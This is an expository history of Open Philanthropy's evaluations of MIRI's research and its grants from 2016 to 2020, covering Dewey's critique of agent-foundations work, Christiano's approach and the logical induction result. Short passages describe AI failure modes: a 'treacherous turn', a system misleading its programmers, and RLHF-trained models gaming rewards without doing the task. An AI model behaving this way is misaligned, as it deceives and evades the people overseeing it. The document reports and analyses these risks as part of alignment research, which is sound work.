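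Soares agreed with the reviewers that the online learning paper and *Inductive Coherence* were technically unimpressive, and said MIRI had finished the proof in the online learning paper in less than a week. But he thought the impressive part was what Garrabrant had done before writing any proofs. Garrabrant had noticed that the ideal agent AIXI fails at reasoning about itself in a way that nobody could easily patch. He had then identified MIRI's two requirements for logical uncertainty as abilities that might fix this, and found that the obvious algorithm for each one ruled out the other. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn each ability into an algorithm, which was the easy part. He accepted that this was reasonable, because it is much harder to tell afterwards how difficult an idea was to come up with.

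Gregory replied that sending weak papers to reviewers was "a pretty surprising error" when people already doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work. He would have sent the best papers by academic standards.

Soares called it an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and MIRI listed four, including the conflict between the two methods, which neither paper was written to present. Before the reviews, Soares had warned Beckstead that academics would probably not like the papers. Soares thought Open Philanthropy took this to mean that it should discount the external reviews but could still rely on its advisers' reviews. He had meant that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, and that the advisers would need to talk to MIRI to see why the papers mattered. MIRI was surprised that Open Philanthropy gave significant weight to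 the advisers' reviews of those papers, and Open Philanthropy was surprised by MIRI's reaction. Soares said that if he had been choosing papers to impress reviewers, he might have replaced these two with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch on Löb's theorem.

MIRI's complaint is partly right. Open Philanthropy had asked for important results but then had academics grade individual papers, and neither of the two relevant papers fully captured the result MIRI cared about most. This weakens the conclusion that MIRI had made little progress. It weakens the conclusion about relevance much less, because Dewey had studied the whole agenda and was not convinced either. The response to the HOL paper also shows that a strange piece of MIRI's work could impress an outside expert.

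#### Whether MIRI had only failed to explain itself

Soares attributed Dewey's doubts to the fact that people at MIRI had thought about these problems for over a decade and had reached views that were hard to convey quickly. He had expected this difficulty with most of the advisers, but the size of the gap with Dewey surprised him because Dewey had worked with MIRI before. Soares blamed himself for much of it. Dewey had asked which specific failures an advanced AI would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares said he had tried to answer when he should have explained that MIRI chose its problems differently. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares discovered that many of his ideas had come across as quite different ones.

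Gregory thought a simpler explanation was that MIRI was not doing much good research. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI. If even they could not see the value of the work, he wrote, MIRI would look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Dewey's case fits Gregory's argument, but Christiano's does not. Christiano may be optimistic because the work takes a long time to understand, as Soares said, or because people who choose to spend years on a subject tend to like it. With one person on each side, the review cannot settle the question.

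Soares also argued that MIRI's unusual intuitions had led it to the alignment problem before almost anyone else, so those intuitions might keep producing useful insights. This is some reason to take MIRI's judgement seriously, and Open Philanthropy had given it weight too. But noticing that a powerful machine might pursue the wrong goals is a different skill from choosing which mathematics will help, and MIRI had a much shorter record of choosing the mathematics.

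### Donors and a bet

The verdict may also have affected other donations. With four days left in its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35–60% of what he would have expected from past years. He worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would now cover MIRI's costs or wanted them to give less. Gregory suspected that a mixed review from a respected funder had made donors less enthusiastic.

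MIRI ended the fundraiser with $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its basic target, and made up the difference with gifts in November and December. It had raised about the same amount in its 2014 fundraisers. Soares mentioned in the post that a few regular donors were giving less that year, but did not say why. Later in the year, Dewey and Beckstead included MIRI in a list of ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors, so they evidently did not want others to stop giving. The verdict could have cost MIRI some donations in the autumn, but the figures do not show that it did.

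Gregory had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017), and Gregory conceded the bet. The money was to go to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI. Gregory took his loss as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. Losing the bet did not prove him wrong about the 2016 papers, since Open Philanthropy could have raised its opinion because of new results rather than better explanations of the old ones.

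## Daniel Dewey's 2017 case against giving the agenda priority

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research, and by early July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, had done so. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) argued that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) deserved some funding but that other alignment research looked more promising. These were his own views. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had commented on a draft, and many of them disagreed with his arguments or probabilities, and sometimes with each other. He thought parts of the post were very likely wrong but didn't know which, and he published it so that people outside this group could correct him.

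### MIRI's argument in four steps

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear reason why its researchers thought HRAD mattered so much. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed cases for the work, but the results neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded them. He fell back on a simpler argument, in his own and Holden Karnofsky's words:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
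2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Without such a description, designers will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, so they should start by finding one.

The claim in these steps is that understanding protects people from mistakes nobody has thought of yet, and none of the steps ties a particular theorem to a particular disaster. Dewey compared this reasoning with basic science, where researchers such as Einstein and Turing found important truths by working on things that lacked a good explanation.

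Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's argument. He thought AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. He also accepted that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless some description of it made them confident it was aligned. But these claims are weaker than MIRI's, because some mistakes could be catastrophic even if minor ones usually are not, and people could become confident in a system without a complete theory of reasoning.

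### No real system had benefited from a complete theory

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. The closest existing examples were Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor, and AIXI, which uses that kind of prediction to choose its actions. Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided the problem. He thought that if HRAD was going to help with advanced AI, some similar theory should already be helping with current AI, especially if advanced AI turns out to resemble current AI.

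Dewey also saw reasons why this might not change. Approximating the ideal might take too much computing power, or might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theory might also use the wrong concepts. For example, a recurrent neural network can learn to predict the next item in a sequence. In theory someone might describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that might not help anyone understand how it works or when it will fail. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might become one too, but MIRI was claiming much more for HRAD.

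In the comments under Dewey's post, Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He gave Shannon, Turing and Bayes as his models for useful basic theory. As in 2016, he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help machine learning the way Bayesian probability already did.

Soares's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks basic theory never helps AI, but it only partly answers Dewey. Dewey had asked for a theory that found or fixed a fault in a particular system, and Soares named theories that help people choose and justify methods. Shannon, Turing and Bayes are also famous because their theories worked, so they are evidence that such a theory can succeed, but not that most attempts do.

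One reader suggested temporal logics as a closer precedent. Programs that run several processes at once often fail because two processes change the same data in the wrong order, or because each waits forever for the other. Computer scientists developed temporal logics to avoid this by letting programmers state requirements, such as that any process requesting a resource will eventually get it. A temporal logic doesn't describe the whole program (it leaves out the user interface, for example), but it makes one difficult part much easier to get right. The reader thought HRAD could do the same for part of an AI system. Dewey found the comparison interesting. It would make HRAD's goal more modest, but the difficulty with neural networks would remain, because programmers write concurrent software themselves and know which code belongs to which process, whereas nobody writes the individual steps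 that a trained network carries out.

Another reader complained that HRAD had no way to learn from experiments. Dewey thought MIRI could gather more evidence than it had. AlphaGo, for example, reasons under logical uncertainty, because the rules of Go determine who would win from any position with perfect play but nobody can compute the answer. MIRI's theory might help explain how such a program could fail. He thought attempts to apply complete theories to real systems were most likely to make him more optimistic. Much of his credence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite unlike the systems of 2017, and he didn't know how to get evidence about that.

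### Few AI researchers backed the agenda

Dewey also thought that if HRAD were very promising, more AI researchers would be advocating it, because he expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science even in an unfamiliar style. He cited the 2016 reviews and gave the most weight to Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, whom he considered among the outsiders best qualified to judge MIRI's work.

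Dewey considered whether researchers might be ignoring HRAD for bad reasons, such as MIRI's position outside academia or the unusual way its researchers wrote about their work. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers thoughtfully and accurately, and some were impressed by the HOL paper, which would be surprising if MIRI's style had put them off. Other topics that MIRI had proposed were also doing better. Researchers at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on how to specify an AI's values and on corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. If MIRI's reputation were the reason for HRAD's neglect, it should have held those topics back too. This comparison supports Dewey's case, though those topics may also have spread because they were easier to fit into existing machine learning research.

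A reader who worked in machine learning replied that the AI community's response was not very informative because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". A later recollection by the researcher David Krueger supports this. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Academics who dismissed the whole field were not judging HRAD in particular, so their silence is weak evidence against it.

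Dewey himself gave a better reason for caution. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers. He based his opinion mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and partly on the absence of good objections. He attributed the lack of wider support to social dynamics and poor communication. He considered the same explanation for HRAD as a whole but rejected it because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely and admired it.

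Dewey's position is consistent, but if good work by MIRI can go largely unsupported in philosophy, then a shortage of advocates in AI is not strong evidence that HRAD is bad. The argument then depends on the opinions of the few people who examined HRAD closely, and those were mostly the advisers who had already taken part in the 2016 review. Dewey also listed decision theory as one of the topics under HRAD. He could still think that it was good philosophy and unlikely to help anyone build a safe AI system, but that is a judgement about its usefulness rather than its popularity.

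A commenter also objected to relying on the four advisers, because all of them either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Open Philanthropy had also given a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, worked, apparently without consulting advisers who might be equally critical of OpenAI. Another commenter defended the choice of Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and said he could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better. The first commenter replied by naming several people, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy. At least some of them would probably have been more sympathetic to HRAD, though Open Philanthropy would then have had to allow for a different bias.

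### Training systems to reason as people approve

Dewey ranked HRAD lower mainly because he saw a better alternative, which he called "learning to reason from humans" and based heavily on Christiano's writing. AI systems usually learned to approximate some function, such as a policy that earned the most reward, and developed their way of making decisions in the process. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning directly, so that it matched human demonstrations or won human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Developers could also train the system to notice unfamiliar situations, or plans that people might not approve of, and to check with people before acting.

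Christiano argued that such a system would not need to understand people perfectly, because even a very vague idea of what people want is enough to tell that they don't want the system to kill them. A system that was only roughly right would still ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's answers would lead it towards the right behaviour.

In the comments, Christiano explained how this could produce systems more capable than people. A person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system then spends an hour on a harder task and trains its successor to do it in milliseconds, and so on. Each system would be smarter than the last, but Christiano hoped it would still reason in ways that people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster. A commenter doubted this because small errors might build up over generations. HRAD's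 research on Vingean reflection concerned the similar problem of how a system can trust a smarter successor.

Wei Dai, the LessWrong contributor whom Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, also raised the problem of competition. If a human overseer rejects a powerful but dangerous technique, a rival with a careless overseer, or none, could use it and get ahead. A commenter thought HRAD might avoid this problem by moving the field away from AI systems that nobody understands. Another replied that both approaches were very unlikely to make AI safe without losing much performance. The second commenter said that MIRI hoped new insights would make AI both better and safer, and that Soares had compared these insights to Judea Pearl's causal models, but that MIRI had not given very good arguments for expecting such insights.

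Another worry was that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano partly agreed, but said his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. He also thought MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. For instance, an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction can settle on a hypothesis that fits all the past data but fails badly in a new situation, just as a neural network can. He suggested working first on the problems both approaches shared, and then on those that mattered mainly to MIRI, such as decision theory and self-reference. Christiano had been the adviser most optimistic about MIRI in 2016, and even he would have put much of the HRAD agenda second.

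Dewey found Christiano's reasons easier to understand than MIRI's, and was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than HRAD. He gave three reasons for not being more confident. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe than formal ones in a system far more capable than people. Some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliable learning. His own arguments were also loose, with little research behind them.

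### Whether people would notice the mistakes in time

Dewey expected that if AI needs the kind of understanding HRAD seeks, earlier and weaker systems would fail in ways that revealed the need. Researchers who cared about alignment would notice and could then return to the theory. He granted that these failures would not reveal every danger, because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need human cooperation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

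In his reply to the four-step argument, Soares said he did not think an AI system had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone could sensibly run it. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the most likely result was a system that didn't work, and another likely result was one that developers could easily see was misaligned. He worried instead that they might be unable to fix the system in a reasonable time, so he reworded the third step to say that small mistakes early in the design can make a system extremely difficult to align later.

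His example was the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program can therefore lose track of where the text ends and write over other data, which is still a major source of security holes.

This version of the argument is more plausible than the one Dewey had written down, but it also supports part of his case. If people can usually see that a system is misaligned, weaker systems should provide some of the warnings he was counting on. The remaining disagreement is whether developers would have time to act on them. C programmers have known about the problem for decades, but too much software depends on the old choice for them to reverse it. AI developers might be in a better position if they could train a new system from scratch, but not if all their methods had the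 same flaw.

One commenter thought the case for HRAD depended on how suddenly AI would improve. If it improved very quickly, developers might have only one chance and would need to get the fundamentals right, which favours HRAD. If it improved gradually, they could test systems and try several safety methods. Dewey did not accept that HRAD was the more principled approach, even if the improvement was sudden. He thought the two approaches differed in which parts of a system's behaviour people specified and which parts it learned. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would create more risk, because researchers would have to notice every critical problem before building the system.

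Soares also objected to the idea that HRAD was mainly protection against unknown dangers. MIRI had several predictable kinds of failure in mind. A system might look for extreme solutions, pursue a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak, or mislead its programmers because their false beliefs help it. MIRI worked on HRAD problems because it expected a better understanding of AI to help with many such failures at once, not because each problem matched one failure. It included logical uncertainty, for example, because any system reasoning realistically about the world will have it.

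This understandably confused Dewey. During the 2016 review he had asked which failures a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent, and learned that MIRI did not choose its problems on that basis. Soares now told him that predictable failures did guide MIRI's choices, but less directly. The two statements are compatible, but a funder cannot easily test a theory meant to help a little with everything. Solving one HRAD problem would not obviously make any particular failure less likely, so MIRI could make progress for years without giving Dewey the evidence he wanted.

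### What the percentages imply

Dewey put rough numbers on his doubts:

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| HRAD would be very helpful once other alignment research is taken into account | about 10% |

He thought decisions should be based on the last figure. The drop from 20% to 10% implies that in about half of the cases where HRAD would have helped on its own, other research would be enough without it.

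Suppose Dewey's 75% is roughly the chance that learning from people will be enough. If this had nothing to do with whether HRAD would help, the chance that HRAD helps and learning from people fails would be $0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%$. Dewey's figure was 10%, a smaller discount from the original 20%, so he must have thought HRAD was more likely to help if learning from people failed. His numbers imply a 40% chance that HRAD would help in that case ($0.10/0.25$), and about 13% if learning from people was enough ($0.10/0.75$). This fits what he wrote, since he expected HRAD to matter most if advanced AI did not resemble current systems, and said that serious problems with learning from people would make him more optimistic about HRAD.

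The step from 25% to 20% is less clear. Part of it may be the difference between a theory that applies and one that helps. If all of it comes from the lack of advocates, Dewey treated that as mild evidence. Odds of 1 to 3 became 1 to 4, which is the right change if HRAD was certain to have few advocates if useless and 75% likely to have few if useful. A much larger change would have been hard to justify after his admission about decision theory.

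### Why Dewey wanted to keep HRAD at its existing size

A 10% chance of being very helpful is quite high for research on what Dewey considered a potential catastrophe. Dewey also trusted MIRI's staff, who had been among the first to make a strong case that AI threatened human survival, and he thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. Few other researchers or funders were likely to support HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also use more money immediately, whereas funding other technical safety work usually took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well.

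Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from AI. HRAD was much less useful for that because few AI researchers were interested in it. Their lack of interest therefore counted against HRAD in two ways. It was evidence that the research was unpromising, and it meant that funding HRAD would attract fewer people to the field. The second argument is easier to defend because it holds whether or not those researchers were right about HRAD.

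Dewey concluded that there should be enough HRAD work to keep producing evidence about its usefulness and to give other researchers a chance to become advocates. MIRI's existing size seemed about right to him for this, and he was ambivalent about recommending money to expand its HRAD work. One commenter suspected that he would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice as big, and thought that a 10% chance of making a decisive difference justified employing everyone available. Another noted that Good Ventures, the foundation that would provide the money, was very rich and that good opportunities in AI safety were scarce. Dewey's reasons support funding some HRAD work, but he gave no calculation showing that MIRI's 2017 size was the right one.

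### What became of training on human feedback

Developers now routinely train AI systems on human feedback, though in a simpler form than Dewey described. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, ranks this among the most influential ways of making language models more helpful and safer, and *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "cornerstone" of alignment after a model's initial training. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, traces its development at OpenAI, where Christiano worked on it, up to the release of ChatGPT. Ngo, a former OpenAI employee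 who now favours agent foundations, argues that in practice the engineers set aside Christiano's theoretical ideas about safety and did much the same as they would have if they had only wanted more capable models.

Dewey was therefore right that learning from people would suit the AI that came next, but RLHF does not train the reasoning itself, which is what he most hoped for. It trains a model to maximise a reward, the usual method he had contrasted with his own proposal. He had expected that a system trained to reason in ways people approve of would not look for edge cases, but models trained for reward do find them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that learn to score highly without completing the task, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still calls this a significant problem. Human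 feedback is also expensive to collect, and people disagree in their judgements. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay based on its author's intuitions, is more encouraging. It describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. By Dewey's own reasoning, RLHF's limits are some reason to be more optimistic about HRAD than he was in 2017, but they are not evidence that HRAD would have solved the problems.

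## Logical induction and the larger grants of 2017 to 2020

On 12 September 2016, six days after announcing the $500,000 grant, MIRI published the result that Dewey and Christiano had reviewed from a private presentation. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor set out a method of assigning probabilities to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improving those probabilities over time. The method meets both of MIRI's requirements for logical uncertainty, whereas each of MIRI's two earlier algorithms had met only one. About a year later, an outside expert's praise for the method helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money.

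### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner posts new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them, while a slow process proves theorems. In their standard example, by day $n$ the process has found every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Good prices should anticipate what the process will prove later.

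*Logical Induction* defines good prices in terms of traders that look for mispriced shares. A trader is a program that places orders each day, and its computing time on day $n$ can grow only like a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. The paper values a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor in any of these cases but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

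Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at $0.20 for distant digits, and about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader sells a share, waits until the digit is known, and then sells a share in another digit. In ten sales it typically collects $2.00 and pays out $1.00 for the single 7, so it gains $0.10 a share. An early run of 7s might cost it several dollars, but it can lose at most $0.80 on each sale and its average gain tends to $0.10, so its losses are bounded and its total gain grows without limit. This means it exploits the market. If the price stayed at $0.05, a trader could instead buy shares and gain an average of $0.05 on each. To avoid being exploited, the market has to move the price toward $0.10. This assumes that no quick rule for choosing digits finds 7s more or less often than one time in ten.

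Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the twenty shares are worth at least $10, whichever of A and B is true.

Traders must react smoothly to prices, so that a tiny change in a price changes their orders only slightly. Without this rule, no market could price a sentence that means "this sentence's price is below 50 cents". At any lower price the sentence is true and traders buy it, and at 50 cents or more it is false and they sell it. If traders instead shift smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, they do neither at some price in between.

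### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders and each day adds more of them to a combined fund. The fund includes several versions of each trader, one that can lose at most $1, one that can lose at most $2, and so on. The version of trader $k$ that can lose at most $b$ dollars has a weight of $1/2^{k+b}$. Even if every version lost as much as it could, the fund would lose only

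$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}\frac{b}{2^{k+b}}=2$$

dollars. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing that day, and the smoothness rule guarantees that such prices exist.

Suppose trader 3 could exploit this market without ever losing more than $4. Its weight in the fund would be $1/2^{7}$, or 1/128. A 128th of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, and the rest of the fund could lose at most $2, so the fund would make unlimited profits too. But the algorithm chose prices that keep the fund's profits limited, so trader 3 cannot exploit the market. The same argument applies to every other trader on the list.

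### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and his co-authors collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that fast traders cannot exploit it, and proved that ten others follow. The main results are these:

- The price of every sentence settles down. In the limit, theorems cost $1, contradictions cost nothing, and all the prices together obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
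- The market learns patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The market eventually learns to give each new claim that "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" a price near $1 by day $n$, however long the program takes to run.
- The market learns frequencies, as with the digits of pi.
- It also learns logical relations, for example that the prices of two mutually exclusive claims should add up to no more than $1.
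- A sentence that the axioms cannot settle never ends up at exactly 0 or 1. Users can therefore add it as a new axiom and keep reasoning from there.
- The market has accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and it trusts its future prices more than its current ones.

"Logical Induction" illustrates the second result with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy would start to trust the new ones without waiting for proofs.

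The last property is relevant to Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a smarter successor. A machine that relies on proof cannot give its successor blanket approval, but a logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) needs only a high probability, which it can assign to its own later beliefs. This is progress, though trusting the same algorithm after it has run for longer is easier than trusting a newly designed machine.

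The algorithm lacks at least three of the 17 properties. One is that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of its cases. No computable method can do this and also end up with consistent beliefs. For example, a logical inductor comes to expect that arithmetic has no short proof of a contradiction, and it can come to expect the same for longer and longer proofs. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the price of "no proof of a contradiction exists" always ends up below $1. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it has no way to select which questions are worth thinking about.

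Garrabrant and his co-authors were unsure whether the algorithm has the remaining two properties. One, which MIRI needed for its work on decision theory, is giving sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

### Which of the 2016 objections it answered

One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had doubted that its three conditions were the right ones. Logical induction rests on a single condition, which is much easier to defend because it adapts a standard argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never permit a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. This is too demanding in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can win every time. Garrabrant and his co-authors kept the argument but required protection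 only from bookmakers who can find their bets quickly.

The result also supplied some of what the reviewers had found lacking. One had wanted natural examples of sensible probabilities, and logical induction provides one by assigning probabilities to distant digits of pi. Another had worried sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute would get meaningless probabilities. A logical inductor must at least make these probabilities consistent with one another and with everything arithmetic proves.

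It is also harder to call the mathematics of logical induction easy than that of the online learning paper, whose main results one reviewer had thought a graduate student could derive in a day or two. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had already used a similar market mechanism in 2012, for an algorithm that bets on events. But MIRI's researchers extended the idea to every sentence of a formal language and derived a long list of properties from one condition. Trying to resolve the conflict between the two earlier methods led to this result, which also supports Soares's view that noticing the conflict was valuable.

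The objection about time remains, because the theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1. They also proved that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so the early prices could be nonsense, as with inductive coherence. Garrabrant and his co-authors leave the algorithm's running time unspecified, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, and they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

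The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had argued that a system can miss patterns and still be safe if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Logical inductors are calibrated on any series of claims in which the share of true ones settles toward a fixed value, but that share does not always settle. If single digits of pi decide longer and longer runs of claims, even a sensible reasoner's record looks badly calibrated most of the time. The coins in the online learning paper cause the same problem. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that the bias disappears if one counts only predictions made after the earlier results are known, which is close to the solution in the online learning paper. Someone running a dangerous system would want assurance about any particular day, which this result does not give.

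The result was a theorem about ideal reasoners, so it also could not settle the advisers' main doubt, which had been whether people building advanced AI would need such a theory.

### How outsiders received it

In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2016) recommended the 130-page paper to mathematicians, economists and AI researchers, among others. He called it "sophisticated" and said he could not do it justice in a paragraph. He was likely to admire the work, since it was partly inspired by his earlier argument that any theory of logical uncertainty must take computing time into account. He did not discuss whether the paper would make AI safer.

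In the comments, Matt Leifer argued that MIRI had solved a "pseudo problem". He thought that rationality forbids only bets that a person believes are certain to lose, so a mathematician can rationally bet against a theorem that nobody has proved. Leifer accepted that this weakens ordinary probability theory. For example, the probability of "red or green" must equal the sum of the two probabilities only for someone who believes that a thing cannot be both, and a red car with green stripes might prove that person wrong. Another commenter replied that MIRI had to assign probabilities to formal sentences because it wanted provably safe AI.

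Leifer's argument removes the charge of irrationality, but it does not determine what probability someone should give to a particular value of a distant digit of pi. On his account, a person who keeps saying 20% is rational as long as their beliefs fit together, whereas MIRI had a reason to prefer 10%. He partly acknowledged this when he said the result identifies conditions under which people should reason inductively about mathematics.

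In July 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the criterion again more briefly. Around that time, Open Philanthropy came to view MIRI's mathematics more favourably.

### The 2017 grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. It gave two main reasons for renewing and increasing its support sooner than it had expected. One was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. It described the researcher as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field, including by at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that it had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so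 a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical that the research was likely to be useful. But it now saw much better support for a more modest claim, that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different the research was from other work on AI safety. It added that it would not generally give another lab a comparable grant based on one such review. The review counted for more in MIRI's case because Open Philanthropy already valued MIRI's long record on the subject and its distinctive views.

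Open Philanthropy did not say how many experts it had asked, and a funder that asks enough of them will probably find one who likes almost anything. One favourable opinion is therefore poor evidence that most good researchers would admire logical induction. It is better evidence for the modest claim that a very good researcher could look closely at the work and find it valuable. The review also bears on Dewey's argument of that summer, in which he said he knew of no group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely and admired it. The reviewer was only one person, but Open Philanthropy now knew of at least one such admirer.

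The grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 amount and not far below the most Open Philanthropy had considered in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, because relying so heavily on one funder makes an organisation fragile.

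### The grants of 2019 and 2020

After 2017, Open Philanthropy changed how it decided what to give MIRI. In April 2019, MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500, in addition to its 2017 funding. The grant was one of the first from a new committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. That November, Open Philanthropy raised the total to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

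Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that members read material from several organisations, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving part of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant. Averaging gives weight to a few strong supporters, whom a majority vote might ignore. If four members voted to give an organisation $5 million and a fifth voted for $15 million, it would get $7 million. Averaging suited a funder willing to back many failures for the sake of a few large successes, and it would have helped any organisation that divided its judges as MIRI did.

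Open Philanthropy acknowledged that in its grantmaking in this area, it had found it hard to decide how much to give each organisation and to understand each one well enough to hold it accountable. It also thought some individual donors overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Its large grants to MIRI in these years, for example, did not follow another review like the one in 2016.

The largest grant came in February 2020, when Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750. Its public explanation was two short paragraphs, with no new assessment of the research. It said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had described them before, and that the committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. For a $500,000 grant in 2016, it had consulted twelve reviewers and advisers and published a long explanation.

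MIRI (2020) said that this grant and the second half of the 2019 grant, as first announced, would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget. About $1.46 million of the new grant was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the foundation's own contribution as $6,243,750.

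| Award | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
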